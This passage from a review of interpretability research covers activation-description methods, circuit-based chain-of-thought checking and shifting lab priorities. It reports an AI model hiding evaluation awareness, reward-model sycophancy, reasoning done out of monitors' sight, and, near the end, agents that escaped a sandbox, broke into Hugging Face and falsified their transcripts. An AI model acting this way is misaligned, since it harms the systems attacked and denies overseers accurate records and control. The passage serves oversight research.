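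A newer method can work without those documents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that AI agents given these descriptions identified the cause of reward-model sycophancy in a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so investigators still have to check the descriptions by other means.

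Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, to look for cases where the model represented its situation as a test without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated such awareness more than 5% of the time, and on seven of those the written output never mentioned it. The method gave a rate of 4% on ordinary use, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence. The rate also changed as predicted when the researchers steered the model's awareness or made the tests more realistic, which is more persuasive.

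### Using circuits to check written reasoning

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether attribution graphs can help identify errors in the reasoning a model writes before answering. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and made a graph for each reasoning step. They then measured properties of each graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to use these measurements to predict whether the step was wrong.

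Each score in the table is the chance that the method rates a wrong step as more suspect than a correct one, so guessing would score 50%. The last column shows how many correct steps the graph method flags when it catches 95% of the errors.

| Task | Graph method | Best other method | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
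| School maths problems | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors that the simpler methods missed. But errors are rare, so false alarms would far outnumber the errors caught. In the true-or-false task, only 0.2% of steps were wrong, or 20 in every 10,000. To catch 19 of those, the graph-based method would also flag about 7,900 correct steps.

The signs of an error also differed from task to task. After training on arithmetic, the classifier scored 57.0% on school maths problems, below the best simple method. After training on school maths, it scored 45.8% on true-or-false expressions, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together worked much better, but checking a new kind of reasoning would first require labelled errors of that kind. Zhao and colleagues also say the method needs too much computation for everyday use.

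When Zhao and colleagues removed every measurement of how the features connect, the classifier's arithmetic score fell only from 92.5% to 90.9%. Simpler facts, such as how many features were active and how strongly, were enough for most of its accuracy. The high score therefore doesn't show that the classifier had learned what a faulty circuit looks like.

They also repaired an error in Llama's answer to 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the result by 7 when it should have added 7. A feature associated with multiplication was unusually active in the last layer. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. They repaired another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These repairs suggest that the features affect the model's answers, but two examples don't show how often such repairs work. The multiplication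 feature was also in the last layer, so it may show what the model was about to write without showing why it multiplied instead of adding.

A correct step can still be a false account of how the model got its answer. Haiku's explanation that it carried the one was good arithmetic but didn't match the circuit. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect such mismatches:

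1. In each sentence of the written reasoning, they pick out a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
2. They trace a small circuit around those tokens, which is much cheaper than tracing every token, and compress it into a list of numbers.
3. They make a second list for each sentence by averaging the model's activations at a middle layer while it processes the sentence.
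4. They build one graph of the whole argument from the circuits and another from the averaged activations, and measure how far apart the two graphs are. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

This method did better than earlier detectors on four datasets. But nobody knows the model's true process, so the datasets label reasoning as unfaithful from observable signs. A high score therefore shows agreement with those signs, which may be wrong in the cases where the circuit would be most useful. Both graphs also come from the model's activations, not directly from what the sentences say. A reviewer can use the distance between the graphs to decide which argument to examine, but not to identify which sentence in it is untrue.

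### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from what it calls ambitious reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say the team now works directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, chooses those where its skills are most useful, and measures progress by experiment. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* describes the general approach as using lightweight tools, such as classifiers and steering, on tasks that stand in for the real problem.

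One reason was that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", as the team put it (quoted in Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). Those behaviours involve large models that act as agents in complicated settings and reason at length, whereas a circuit for the next token after "Dallas" covers a single, much simpler prediction.

SAEs had also disappointed the team. Its earlier post, which appears in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, reports in its title negative results on downstream tasks (practical uses, rather than measures of the SAE itself) and a decision to give SAE research lower priority. *AxBench* also reported disappointing results, with simpler methods beating SAE features. A feature can correspond to something in the model and still be a worse tool than one made for the job, so these results don't show that the features are unreal.

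DeepMind's team still uses internal evidence. It investigates what drove a particular behaviour, such as an apparently misaligned action, and develops classifiers to detect harmful actions from activations.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced many of the circuits for Haiku, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand a network's mechanisms, and that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that full understanding had proved difficult, but others concern the need for safety work. Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems, because newer models do more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without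 written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

Henry describes an investigation conducted without internal evidence. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators couldn't run the main model again, and nothing in the published reports suggests that anyone examined its activations.

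Anthropic's team now uses evidence from models' internals to monitor them and to investigate incidents, and these uses need claims of different strength. A monitor can work with a signal that only predicts trouble, as long as it still does so in situations unlike those it was trained on. An investigator who says why a model acted as it did is making a causal claim, which needs interventions and a test against rival explanations. Anthropic's production models already have monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
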